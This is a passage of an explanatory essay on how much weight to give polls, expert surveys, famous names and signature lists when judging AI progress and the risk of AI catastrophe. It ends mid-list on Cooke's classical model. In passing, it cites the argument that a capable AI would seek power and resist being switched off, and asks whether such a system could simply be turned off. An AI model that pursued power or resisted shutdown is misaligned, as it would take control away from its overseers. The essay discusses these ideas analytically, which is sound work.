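The largest forecasting error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure explains less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

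By contrast, the respondents overestimated public concern. Some expected job losses and fears about safety to make AI a leading national issue within the year. The share of Americans who named technology as the top problem rose but stayed below 1%. The analysis suggests that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, and that people who work on a technology may overestimate how much others think about it.

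Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. It did so for cybersecurity (median forecast 60%), model autonomy (65%), and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (30%). Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. On weapons, many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats. A model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which they wrongly doubted AI could do.

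About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench contained it, so people were slightly too cautious there, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. Epoch AI attributes the weaker forecasts outside the benchmarks to people having less good data to extrapolate from.

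## Whether the answers are independent of one another

Everyone who answered the AI Digest survey saw the same outdated revenue figure, which helped push their forecasts too low, and averaging 421 answers could not remove that error. Poll answers can become linked when people copy one another (herding), learn from the same sources, or read the same question, whose wording nudges them in the same direction. Each kind of link reduces the effective number of answers, and a private questionnaire prevents only herding.

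### What happens when people see one another's guesses

Herding is the easiest of these links to study, because an experimenter can control who sees what. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested it on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). The students estimated six facts about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006, and earned money for coming close. Each student sat in a cubicle and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two questions, everybody's answers on another two, and no information on the last two.

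A few students guessed far too high, which distorted the arithmetic means. Switzerland has 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean first guess was 2,644. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which is much less sensitive to very large numbers and gave 132.

When students saw one another's answers, their guesses became much less spread out, but the group's error fell only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. In a group of 12, the ideal is six guesses on each side of the truth, and seeing others' answers reduced the number on the side with fewer guesses by about one. The students still became more confident.

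"Undermine" is a strong word for this. By Page's identity, if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. The students learned something from one another without making their average less accurate. But their agreement misled anyone outside the group who took twelve similar, confident answers as a sign that the answers were right.

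Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, used groups of 40 and got a more encouraging result. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Most participants guessed once alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. According to Becker (2018), a thesis of the same title that includes the study, there were 1,360 participants, 320 of whom revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

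In 13 of the groups, everyone had four neighbours. The spread of answers in these groups fell by 43%. The error of the group's average fell by about a tenth, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. This seems to be because people whose first guess was good changed it less, so good guesses had more influence on the average as other people revised theirs. People who revised alone barely improved, and their group averages didn't improve at all.

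In another 13 groups, one randomly chosen person was connected to everyone, and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. These groups showed no reliable gain in accuracy. When the central person's guess moved the group's average towards the truth, the error of that average fell by 43%, and when it moved the average away from the truth, the error rose by 19%.

#### Earnings forecasts

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could normally see the current average and one another's forecasts before making their own. In 2015 the site hid this information from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks. The researchers paired each blind forecast with an ordinary one that someone else made within a day of it.

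Individually, the blind forecasts were a little worse than the ordinary ones, but their average was better, beating the ordinary average in 62 of 103 cases. If the two methods were equally good, the blind average would have about a one in 40 chance of winning at least 62 times. That is decent evidence, but much weaker than the paper's reported odds of less than one in 10,000 would imply.

A smaller pilot, on 13 stocks, avoided the problem of comparing different people. Users made a blind forecast, then saw the others' forecasts and could revise. The average of the first forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks and less accurate for two. This convinced Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other people's forecasts until a user has made one. Its average then beat the Wall Street average for 64% of stocks, up from 57%, although a before-and-after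 comparison can't rule out other causes.

#### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict is about group size. Becker ran simulations on the Zurich data and concluded that groups of 12 were too small to reveal an improvement like the one in the groups of 40.

The results probably differ from those on Estimize because Becker's participants all guessed alone before any influence began. On Estimize, people forecast one after another, so an early mistake could shape later forecasts. Some users also had far more readers than others, and Da and Huang found that these influential users were no more accurate. A website where many people read the same few forecasters resembles the groups with one person in the centre. Finally, an Estimize user might be a customer or employee of the company and know something that others don't, which is lost if that user follows the crowd. People guessing about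 a jar of candies have no such inside information.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats centralisation, the degree to which a few people dominate a network, as the property that determines the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this is too simple. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two with students and candies, and found that the effect of centralisation depended on how the first guesses were distributed. Central influence reduced the group's error on questions where a few people guessed absurdly high, but increased it where the guesses were spread more evenly. Absurdly high guesses raise a plain average, whereas a group that relies on one random member usually avoids them, because that member is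 unlikely to have made one. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had used a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion, that the benefit of influence depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start.

Researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI are heavily skewed, with a few centuries away, so discussion among equals may not always improve them. Organisers should probably collect private answers first and keep them, because they can't recover those answers after a discussion.

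### Do numbers count when believers depend on one another?

Philosophers have argued about the more basic question of whether a dependent opinion adds anything at all. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* starts with someone cheating in a logic exam. Anna, Beth and Chad are equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite one, so the cheat should go with Beth and Chad. But if Chad copied from Beth, there is only one independent answer on each side.

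This verdict rests on the principle that an extra opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions we have already counted. Adam Elga called this principle "completely uncontroversial", and Thomas Kelly accepts it too, though he disagrees with Elga about much else in the debate over disagreement. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, quotes a passage in which Kelly points out that the intellectual case for a religion does not get stronger because its followers have more children.

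Jennifer Lackey rejects the principle. Chad may have checked Beth's working before he copied it, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic. Either way, his agreement is some evidence for her answer, because someone competent looked at her or her work and found no reason for doubt. If Chad would have copied any answer, however silly, he is less rational than Beth, and we can ignore him for that reason, without any principle about dependence. David Coady also criticised the principle, in a 2006 reply to the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He agreed that it is often a bad idea to go by how many people hold a view, but thought that dependent opinions can add something.

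Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational and the number of people on each side still doesn't matter. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by the way chickens walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because each rests on a single method and the methods are equally reliable.

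His explanation is that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions we already had. It also accounts for Lackey's cases. If Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's work, we couldn't be sure he would agree with her, so his agreement adds something. On this view, dependence comes in degrees, and an opinion counts for more the harder it was to predict.

Experts who draw on the same source can still each add evidence. Alves and Posselt give the example of two experts who separately come to believe a claim after reading the same new book. Each could have found the book unconvincing, so a layperson who hears both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears only the first. Similarly, a researcher who reads a well-known report on AI, checks its reasoning and accepts it adds some evidence beyond the report itself. A researcher who has only heard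 the report's conclusion adds almost nothing, but a poll will record the same number for both.

### Whom people defer to about AI

Sam Clarke, a researcher on AI risk, argued in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) that few people who state an AI timeline, meaning a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, have worked one out for themselves. Clarke suspected that people commonly treat one another's timelines as independent evidence when the timelines come from the same ten or so people.

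If a group of people divides into blocs and everyone in a bloc repeats the same source, the effective number of answers is the square of the total divided by the sum of the squared bloc sizes. For example, 100 people split evenly among ten sources give 100² / (10 × 10²) = 10 effective answers. If instead 40 of the 100 repeat one person's date and the other 60 answer independently, the effective number is 100² / (40² + 60), or about 6, far fewer than the 60 independent answers. An organiser who knew about the 40 could count their date once and have 61 separate answers.

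In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related site LessWrong responded to a post inviting readers to take a survey. It asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, which would make the number of separate sources even smaller.

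The respondents were 91 volunteers from one community, so the exact ranking means little. The survey probably understates deference, since people there like to be seen thinking for themselves and some of the less popular sources may defer to Cotra or Kokotajlo. No larger survey of this kind seems to have followed. The community still matters for the polls, because many of the 2022 tournament's experts and LEAP's respondents had ties to effective altruism. It is unknown how often ordinary machine-learning researchers defer, and to whom.

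A view held out of deference can still be right. One commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to pass a certain milestone. Almost none of them could say why, and when he asked around, he traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It came true about a year later. Anyone who had counted these as a dozen independent forecasts would have been right about the milestone but much too confident.

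Another commenter pointed out that people also move away from the views of people they distrust. If a critic of deep learning predicts slow progress, a community that dislikes the critic may become more certain of fast progress. Its members' answers are then not independent, just as they wouldn't be if the members had copied a friend.

People also choose their field partly because of what they already believe. A third commenter noted that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. Few people would take the 70% as strong evidence for God, because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Specialists in AI risk presumably entered their field in a similar way, so their agreement that the risk is serious is weaker evidence than one would expect from their numbers. This is no evidence that they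 are wrong, since people would also enter the field if the danger were real.

### How this applies to each kind of poll

The contributors to the 2015 Edge collection could not copy one another, but they all answered the same prompt from Brockman, and many belonged to his social circle. This overlap is a serious problem for a reader counting how many contributors hold a view, but it matters little to one looking for arguments, since an argument is as good in one essay as in thirty.

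The AI Impacts respondents also answered alone, but they follow the same news. Their date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, as thousands of people who mostly don't know one another changed their minds together. They could have overreacted to ChatGPT or learned something from it. A common influence is harmless if it is a fact that bears on the question, since groups track the truth by responding to such facts. But while the news is fresh, it is hard to tell whether a striking product is also informative.

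The survey's wording is a clearer case of shared error, because AI Impacts gave different people different questions. At least one of the 2023 dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, must be wrong by 34 years or more. If machines master every task in 2080, for example, the first date is 33 years too early and the second at least 36 years too late. Doubling the number of respondents wouldn't reduce this error, because everyone who got a given question read the same words.

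Tournaments allow the most copying and also make it the easiest to study. In 2022 the participants forecast alone before they joined teams, much as Becker's participants guessed alone before seeing their neighbours' answers, so the organisers have a record of what they thought before the tournament let them influence one another. Superforecasters and experts remained far apart after months of argument, so there is little sign of herding between the two groups. Agreement within each group could have come from earlier contact. By Barnett's test, an answer counts for less as a separate opinion if colleagues can predict it, and superforecasters were good at predicting one another's answers. The 88 superforecasters therefore count as far fewer than 88 independent forecasters, and the same is probably true of the 29 AI experts.

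LEAP's panelists fill in their forms separately, but many presumably joined on another expert's recommendation, and they see the same background figures before they answer.

### Measuring shared error

When outcomes are known, shared error can easily be measured by dividing the squared error of the group's average by the average squared error of its members. If the errors of n members are independent and unbiased, the ratio is about 1/n, and if everyone makes the same error, it is 1. Averaged over many questions, the ratio for a large group is roughly the r in the effective-number formula, except that it also includes any bias the whole group shares. For Galton's ox, the ratio is 0.6 / 2,956.0, or about 0.0002, so almost none of the error was shared.

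The groups of 40 with four neighbours each were different. Before anyone saw another answer, the error of the average was 0.70 on a scale where the typical spread of a group's guesses was 0.96, according to Becker and colleagues. The squares are 0.49 and 0.92, and the members' average squared error is their sum, so the ratio is roughly 0.49 / 1.41, or 0.35. After two rounds of influence the error was 0.62 and the spread 0.55, which gives a ratio of about 0.56. These figures are rough because they use averages across many questions, but they show that the participants' errors became more alike while the average became more accurate. A high ratio therefore means that asking more people of the same kind would hardly improve a poll, not that the poll is wrong.

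Nobody seems to have published this ratio for a poll about AI. Anyone could calculate it by comparing the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has released from its 2023 survey with what happened on the milestones that AI has since reached. The ratio would probably be high, because the 2022 panel predicted nine milestones too late and none too early, and independent, unbiased errors would almost never produce that pattern.

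The method doesn't work for catastrophe because there is no outcome to compare with the answers. Organisers could still measure how far people's answers depend on what they have seen. AI Impacts could tell a random half of its next respondents that the median researcher in 2023 put the risk of extinction at 5%, and tell the other half nothing. If the informed half gave answers much closer to 5%, we would know that researchers' estimates move towards a published number, and that successive surveys may agree partly because respondents have seen earlier results. It would be easier still to ask respondents whose views they rely on, which would let the organisers count each source once.

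## How much fame in another field should count

Suppose a reader learns that a famous physicist thinks AI could wipe out humanity, but knows nothing about the physicist's reasons or any work the physicist has done on AI. How much should the reader change their own estimate of the risk? If the reader knew the reasons, they could judge those directly, and the physicist's fame would hardly matter.

How much an eminent physicist's worry about AI should count depends on how much more likely the physicist would be to worry if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 19. The reader thinks 60 in 100 eminent physicists would be worried if AI were heading for catastrophe, and 50 in 100 if it were not, since frightening ideas appeal to clever people either way. By Bayes' rule, one physicist's worry multiplies the odds by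 60/50, giving 1.2 to 19, or about 6%. If a person were three times as likely to worry when the danger was real, that person's worry would raise the odds to 3 to 19, or about 14%. Ten worried physicists would raise the estimate from 5% to about 25% if their opinions were independent, but far less if they had all read the same few articles.

So the dispute over fame is about the size of that ratio. Nobody can measure it for AI catastrophe, but philosophers have argued about when expertise in one field carries over to another, and psychologists have tested how well prominent people forecast.

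### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, describes people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and the makers of vitamin pills helped pay for his campaign.

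Ballantyne counts someone as an expert in a field if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. He calls a question hybridized if it needs evidence or skills from several fields. What killed the dinosaurs is one such question, because palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers each have part of the answer. The risk of an AI catastrophe is another. It depends on how fast machine learning advances, but also on whether an AI could make a pathogen, how governments would react, and whether a competent planner tends to seek power. By this standard, a machine-learning researcher who gives a probability of human extinction is also trespassing, though less than a novelist would be.

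Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has nothing relevant to contribute. He accepts this defence when he dismisses astrology, although astrologers know things about astrology that he does not. A physicist could use it against research on AI risk only after studying that research closely enough to show that it is empty, and would then no longer be much of an outsider.
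- The trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. This would work if physics ruled out machines more capable than people, but nobody has shown that it does.
- The trespasser's skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this to be among the most common defences, and he spends the most time on it.

Experiments on learning show that skills sometimes carry over to new tasks. In 1941, psychologists had boys in Cincinnati shoot BB guns at a target under water. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed, but the second task was almost the same as the first. In a Brazilian study, children who sold corn and peanuts could do sums in the street that they couldn't do with pencil and paper at school. When professional historians and high-school students interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution, specialists in American history did best,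 then other historians, then the students, but physics and AI risk are much further apart than two periods of history.

Ballantyne concludes that a trespasser should usually either learn the second field or become less confident, and that working with someone from that field can help. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think the defence from skill and evidence is available more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they add that a justified trespasser must also know how, and to whom, to defer. The physicist Anthony Aguirre did something like this when he based the forecast in his Edge essay on AI experts' probabilities.

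Another objection, raised by the economics writer Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, concerns who draws the boundaries between fields. This matters a great deal for AI because no university department owns the question of whether AI will end civilisation. The philosophers who first wrote about the danger were trespassers if the field belongs to machine-learning researchers, but most of those researchers are trespassers if it belongs to people who study the danger full-time.

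Ballantyne asks what a trespasser should believe, but the reader has to decide how much weight to give a trespasser's belief, usually without knowing whether any of the defences apply. In a newspaper, a physicist who has studied AI for two years looks much the same as one who gave a reporter an offhand answer.

### Tetlock's twenty years of forecasts

Philip Tetlock, who later helped to lead the 2022 tournament, spent about two decades scoring the forecasts of people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, count 284 people and 82,361 forecasts. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), count some 28,000 predictions. The counts presumably differ because each question asked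 for three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

Tetlock asked people to make forecasts about places and topics both inside and outside their specialities. A typical question listed three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the forecaster divided ten points among them. Tetlock compared the forecasts with those of undergraduates, with rules that extended recent trends, and with an imaginary chimp that gave every outcome an equal chance.

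The experts were barely more accurate than chance and less accurate than the simple rules. They were no more accurate in their own speciality than outside it, and Collins notes that knowledge of a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that things experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

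The blog Isegoria quotes Tetlock as finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who weren't sought after. He thinks the media are partly responsible, because a producer will pick a guest who is sure of a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects little change. Gardner and Tetlock put the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes at "disconcertingly close to zero", at least for politics and economics.

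Better forecasters differed from worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the better group foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds fairly easily, and the worse group hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs 59% as far as Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs only 19%. In the book's first chapter, which appears in Barnes & Noble's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, Tetlock remarks that science prizes people who can reduce complexity to an underlying simplicity, nearly the opposite of what helped his forecasters. The habits that win physicists a Nobel Prize may make them slightly worse at forecasting society, but this is only a guess, because Tetlock did not test physicists.

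#### What the study offers the outsider

The same results also give some support to the opinions of eminent outsiders. If specialists forecast no better than informed non-specialists, it is hard to dismiss someone's opinion just because they trained in another field. CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm that summarised the book, reports that people who forecast well in their own area also did so outside it, which Ballantyne's examples would not lead one to expect. Both can be true if general forecasting skill carries over between fields, since that skill shows up in scored forecasts and not in prizes.

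The outsider still has to be informed. Undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and Gardner and Tetlock say extra knowledge stops helping at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. A novelist may have passed that point after following AI closely for years, but not just by watching some films about robots.

Tetlock's questions may also have understated how much the experts knew. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* that they were too hard for experts and too easy for "chimps", meaning random guessers. The three options were always sensible, so nobody could gain by knowing that an economy will not grow by a million per cent. People can make absurd claims in a public argument about AI, so a researcher's ability to recognise them is more useful there than it was in Tetlock's questionnaire. Extra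 knowledge may also keep improving forecasts about technology past the point where it stops helping with elections. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts were less surprised than superforecasters by how fast language models improved, though that is only one case.

According to CXO Advisory, Tetlock's experts overestimated the chance of rare events by more than his well-informed amateurs did. If the same is true of AI, specialists' estimates of catastrophe are probably too high, and an informed outsider's lower estimate deserves some weight. But Tetlock studied political and economic events of kinds people had seen before, so the finding may not apply to AI.

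Outsiders may have less at stake, too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of about 10–25% that AI ends in doom, while their companies keep building it. It is hard to say which way their interests push, since a high number makes the product sound powerful and a low one helps keep regulators away. People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe also have an interest, since their jobs would make little sense if there were no danger. A physicist's salary doesn't depend on the answer, although alarming predictions bring invitations to speak.

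A reader should give the famous physicist's opinion about as much weight as that of any intelligent person who has followed the subject equally closely. The prize adds very little, and the reader should discount the physicist's confidence.

### What a famous name does to readers

People take into account the field in which someone earned their reputation. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) had about 400 people take an online quiz on several topics, in which they could copy another player's answer. A player's prestige was the number of times others had already copied them. When participants could see a player's prestige both on the topic in question and across the whole quiz, most went by prestige on the topic. This was sensible, although prestige on a single topic was based on fewer observations.

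But when participants didn't have that information and were offered either a player's prestige on a different topic or a meaningless player number, they preferred the prestige. This may also have been sensible, because someone who is good at one part of a quiz is often good at another. Many newspaper readers are in a similar position, since they don't know who is respected among researchers on AI risk but have heard of Stephen Hawking. Relying on prestige from another field seems to be common outside the laboratory too. *The Big Man Mechanism* describes research on university sports teams in which members sought advice on many topics from prestigious teammates.

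A second experiment tested how an author's name affects people's judgment of the work itself. In 2021, Jürgen Huber of the University of Innsbruck and colleagues asked about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known younger colleague. Some invitations named only Smith, some named only Inoua and some named neither. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named neither author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

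The researchers then randomly assigned the three versions, which all had the same text, to the people who had agreed to review without seeing a name, so nobody in the comparison had agreed because of Smith. In the results published in 2022, 23% of these reviewers recommended rejection when the paper carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried none and 65% when it carried Inoua's.

A laureate's name is some evidence that a calculation is right, so reviewers with no time to check it can reasonably give the name some weight. But a review is meant to assess the paper, and the name seems to have changed what the reviewers saw in it. Smith was also writing in his own discipline, so the experiment does not show what happens when the famous author is an outsider. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments of this kind are rare and that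 their results sometimes conflict.

A reader can test an argument about AI by imagining it under a stranger's name. If it becomes much less convincing, the reader was relying on the author's reputation and should ask what the author is known for.

### Who the experts on AI risk are

If fame elsewhere counts for little, it would be natural to turn to the real experts. The trouble is that different groups have a claim to the title, and their answers differ by a factor of more than sixty:

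| Group | Question | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 59 leaders of work on AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| 29 AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

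The questions differ, and two of the differences tend to raise the first figure, which covers every cause and includes disempowerment. Some of the 59 distinguished disempowerment sharply from extinction, and one put extinction itself below 10%. But the wording can't explain the whole gap with the AI researchers, whose question also included disempowerment and covered about two more decades. Among the 59, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the lowest was 5%, equal to the AI researchers' median.

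The 59 were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. People who choose careers in this field are already more likely to be concerned about the risk, and one critic complained that the organisers had also invited people partly because they shared a set of views. The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk would select for such views. The 25% therefore describes this community's beliefs well, but it would probably be high whether or not the danger is real.

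Each group has part of the expertise that Ballantyne describes. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, people in AI safety know the arguments about how they could go wrong, and superforecasters know how often predictions of upheaval fail. Nobody has shown that any of these groups can answer the question reliably. Ballantyne allows for this, and gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was an expert on the physics of his day but held many wrong views because the evidence he needed did not yet exist.

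#### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether researchers who know the safety arguments are more worried. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were safety researchers.

Many of the researchers in Field's survey did not know the basic vocabulary of AI risk. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the name for Steve Omohundro's argument in the Edge collection that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates how familiar the researchers were with the term.

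Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation (−0.23) was real but weak, and familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast looks larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is roughly four people.

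Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. His data fit that explanation, but they fit others equally well:

- People learn the arguments and become worried because the arguments are good.
- People who are already worried go looking for the arguments, and learn the terms on the way.
- People who find the first few arguments weak stop reading. They remain unfamiliar with the field because they are sceptical, just as most critics of astrology have never learned to cast a horoscope.
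- Friends, courses or jobs supply both the vocabulary and the worry.

The safety researchers in the sample show how the last of these could work. There were only about ten, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.6 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. Ten people who are both very familiar with the ideas and very worried could produce much of a weak correlation among 111 respondents, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's views.

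Field also ran an experiment, which is the right way to separate these explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is only slight evidence against the first explanation, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The smaller project that followed the 2022 tournament is better evidence, because its sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the subject. Their median estimate barely changed, but they probably already knew the main arguments. Nobody seems to have run a convincing test, which would randomly assign researchers who know little about AI safety to a serious course on it, including the best objections, and ask for their estimates a year later.

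### Signatures

Both sides of the debate appeal to famous people. Those who think the danger is exaggerated can quote Steven Pinker or the other eminent sceptics in the Edge collection, while those who are worried can quote Hawking and, since 2023, cite two statements with long lists of signatures.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and the musician Grimes also signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence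 until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute advertises them as AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, policymakers, national security staff and actors. They include Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

These lists are weak evidence about the size of the risk. Nobody has published how many people declined to sign, so there is no percentage to compare with a poll. The 2023 sentence contains no probability, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%. Signatures also don't include the signers' reasons. The 2023 list did establish that concern about extinction was not confined to the fringe, because it included people who had built the technology and people who were selling it. Grimes's signature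 was not further evidence of this, although it may have attracted more readers.

The 2025 list is different because its signatories were making a demand about policy. Whether superintelligence can be built safely is a question for specialists, but an actor's opinion counts as much as a computer scientist's on whether the public should have a say before anyone builds it. The mixture of names, from Bannon on the right to former officials of Democratic administrations, makes sense as a sign of broad political support, but not as a panel of experts on whether the ban is necessary.

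### Hinton, LeCun and Goldman's tests

Readers face the hardest case when both sides have the same kind of fame. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio for their work on neural networks. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Hinton's estimate of the chance of doom as about 50% and LeCun's as 0%.

Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

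Hinton has a modest lead over LeCun on the arguments. He says that there are few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and he agrees with Omohundro that a capable system will seek power whatever its goal. LeCun agrees with Pinker that the wish to dominate does not come with intelligence. He adds that designers can build in limits, and that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI. The claim about language models is the easiest for an outsider to check, and it looks much less plausible now that systems built on them prove theorems that mathematicians could not. Whether designers can build in such limits is still an open question.

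Counting the experts on each side doesn't favor either man much. Bengio sides with Hinton, but the AI researchers' median of 5% lies between Hinton's 50% and LeCun's zero. It is closer to LeCun's estimate in absolute terms and closer to Hinton's in relative terms, because 50% is ten times 5%, while the ratio of 5% to zero is infinite. The 2023 survey does count against LeCun's certainty, since nearly half of the researchers gave at least 10%.

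Qualified judges have honoured both men. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but for his work on neural networks, not his views on extinction. The problem of fame from another field therefore applies here too, though less strongly.

Hinton and LeCun differ in what they stand to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company developing an alternative to language models, so he would benefit if language models disappoint. That doesn't make him wrong, and he held these opinions long before he started the company. Still, a reader who knew nothing else would lean towards Hinton.

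Hinton and LeCun have both made forecasts that failed, Hinton by expecting too much of AI too soon and LeCun by expecting too little. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and many can't find enough of them. In early 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

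Hinton said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but usually gave 10–20% to account for people he respected who thought it was lower. The lower figure reflects the deference that Levy and Varley recommend. It is also partly a summary of other people's opinions, so a reader who has already counted those people should not treat it as an independent estimate. Goldman's tests give a reader decent grounds to reject LeCun's zero, but they do not show that Hinton's 50% is better supported than 5%.

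## Weighting people by their record, and whether a short-term record bears on long-term risk

Hinton and LeCun each have a failed forecast, but one failure each is little basis for comparing them. A fairer method is to ask every expert the same test questions, score the answers, and give the better scorers more weight on the question of interest. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst based in the Netherlands, and two colleagues proposed the best-known version, the classical model, in 1988. Scientists relied on it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, according to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), and others have used it in public health and aviation safety.

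### Cooke's classical model

The procedure has six steps:

1. The organiser writes about ten test questions from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organiser knows them or soon will.
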